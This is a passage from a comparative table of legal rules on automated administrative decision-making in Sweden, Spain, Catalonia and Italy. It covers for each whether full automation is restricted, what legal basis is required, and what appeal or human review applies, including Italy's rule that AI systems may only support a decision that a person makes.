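| Sweden | No | None beyond § 28 | No special right in § 28; general rules on correction and appeal |
| Spain | No | Responsible bodies named in advance; at national level, a published resolution | Appeal to the body named as responsible |
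| Catalonia | Yes, unless objective criteria determine the result; disputed where the authority sets them itself | General statute | Ordinary administrative appeal |
| Italy, conventional algorithms | No, if the authority has exercised its discretion in the design | None specific to discretion | A human must be able to check and refute the result |
| Italy, AI systems | Full automation is excluded for bound decisions too | AI may only support a decision | A person decides and is solely responsible |
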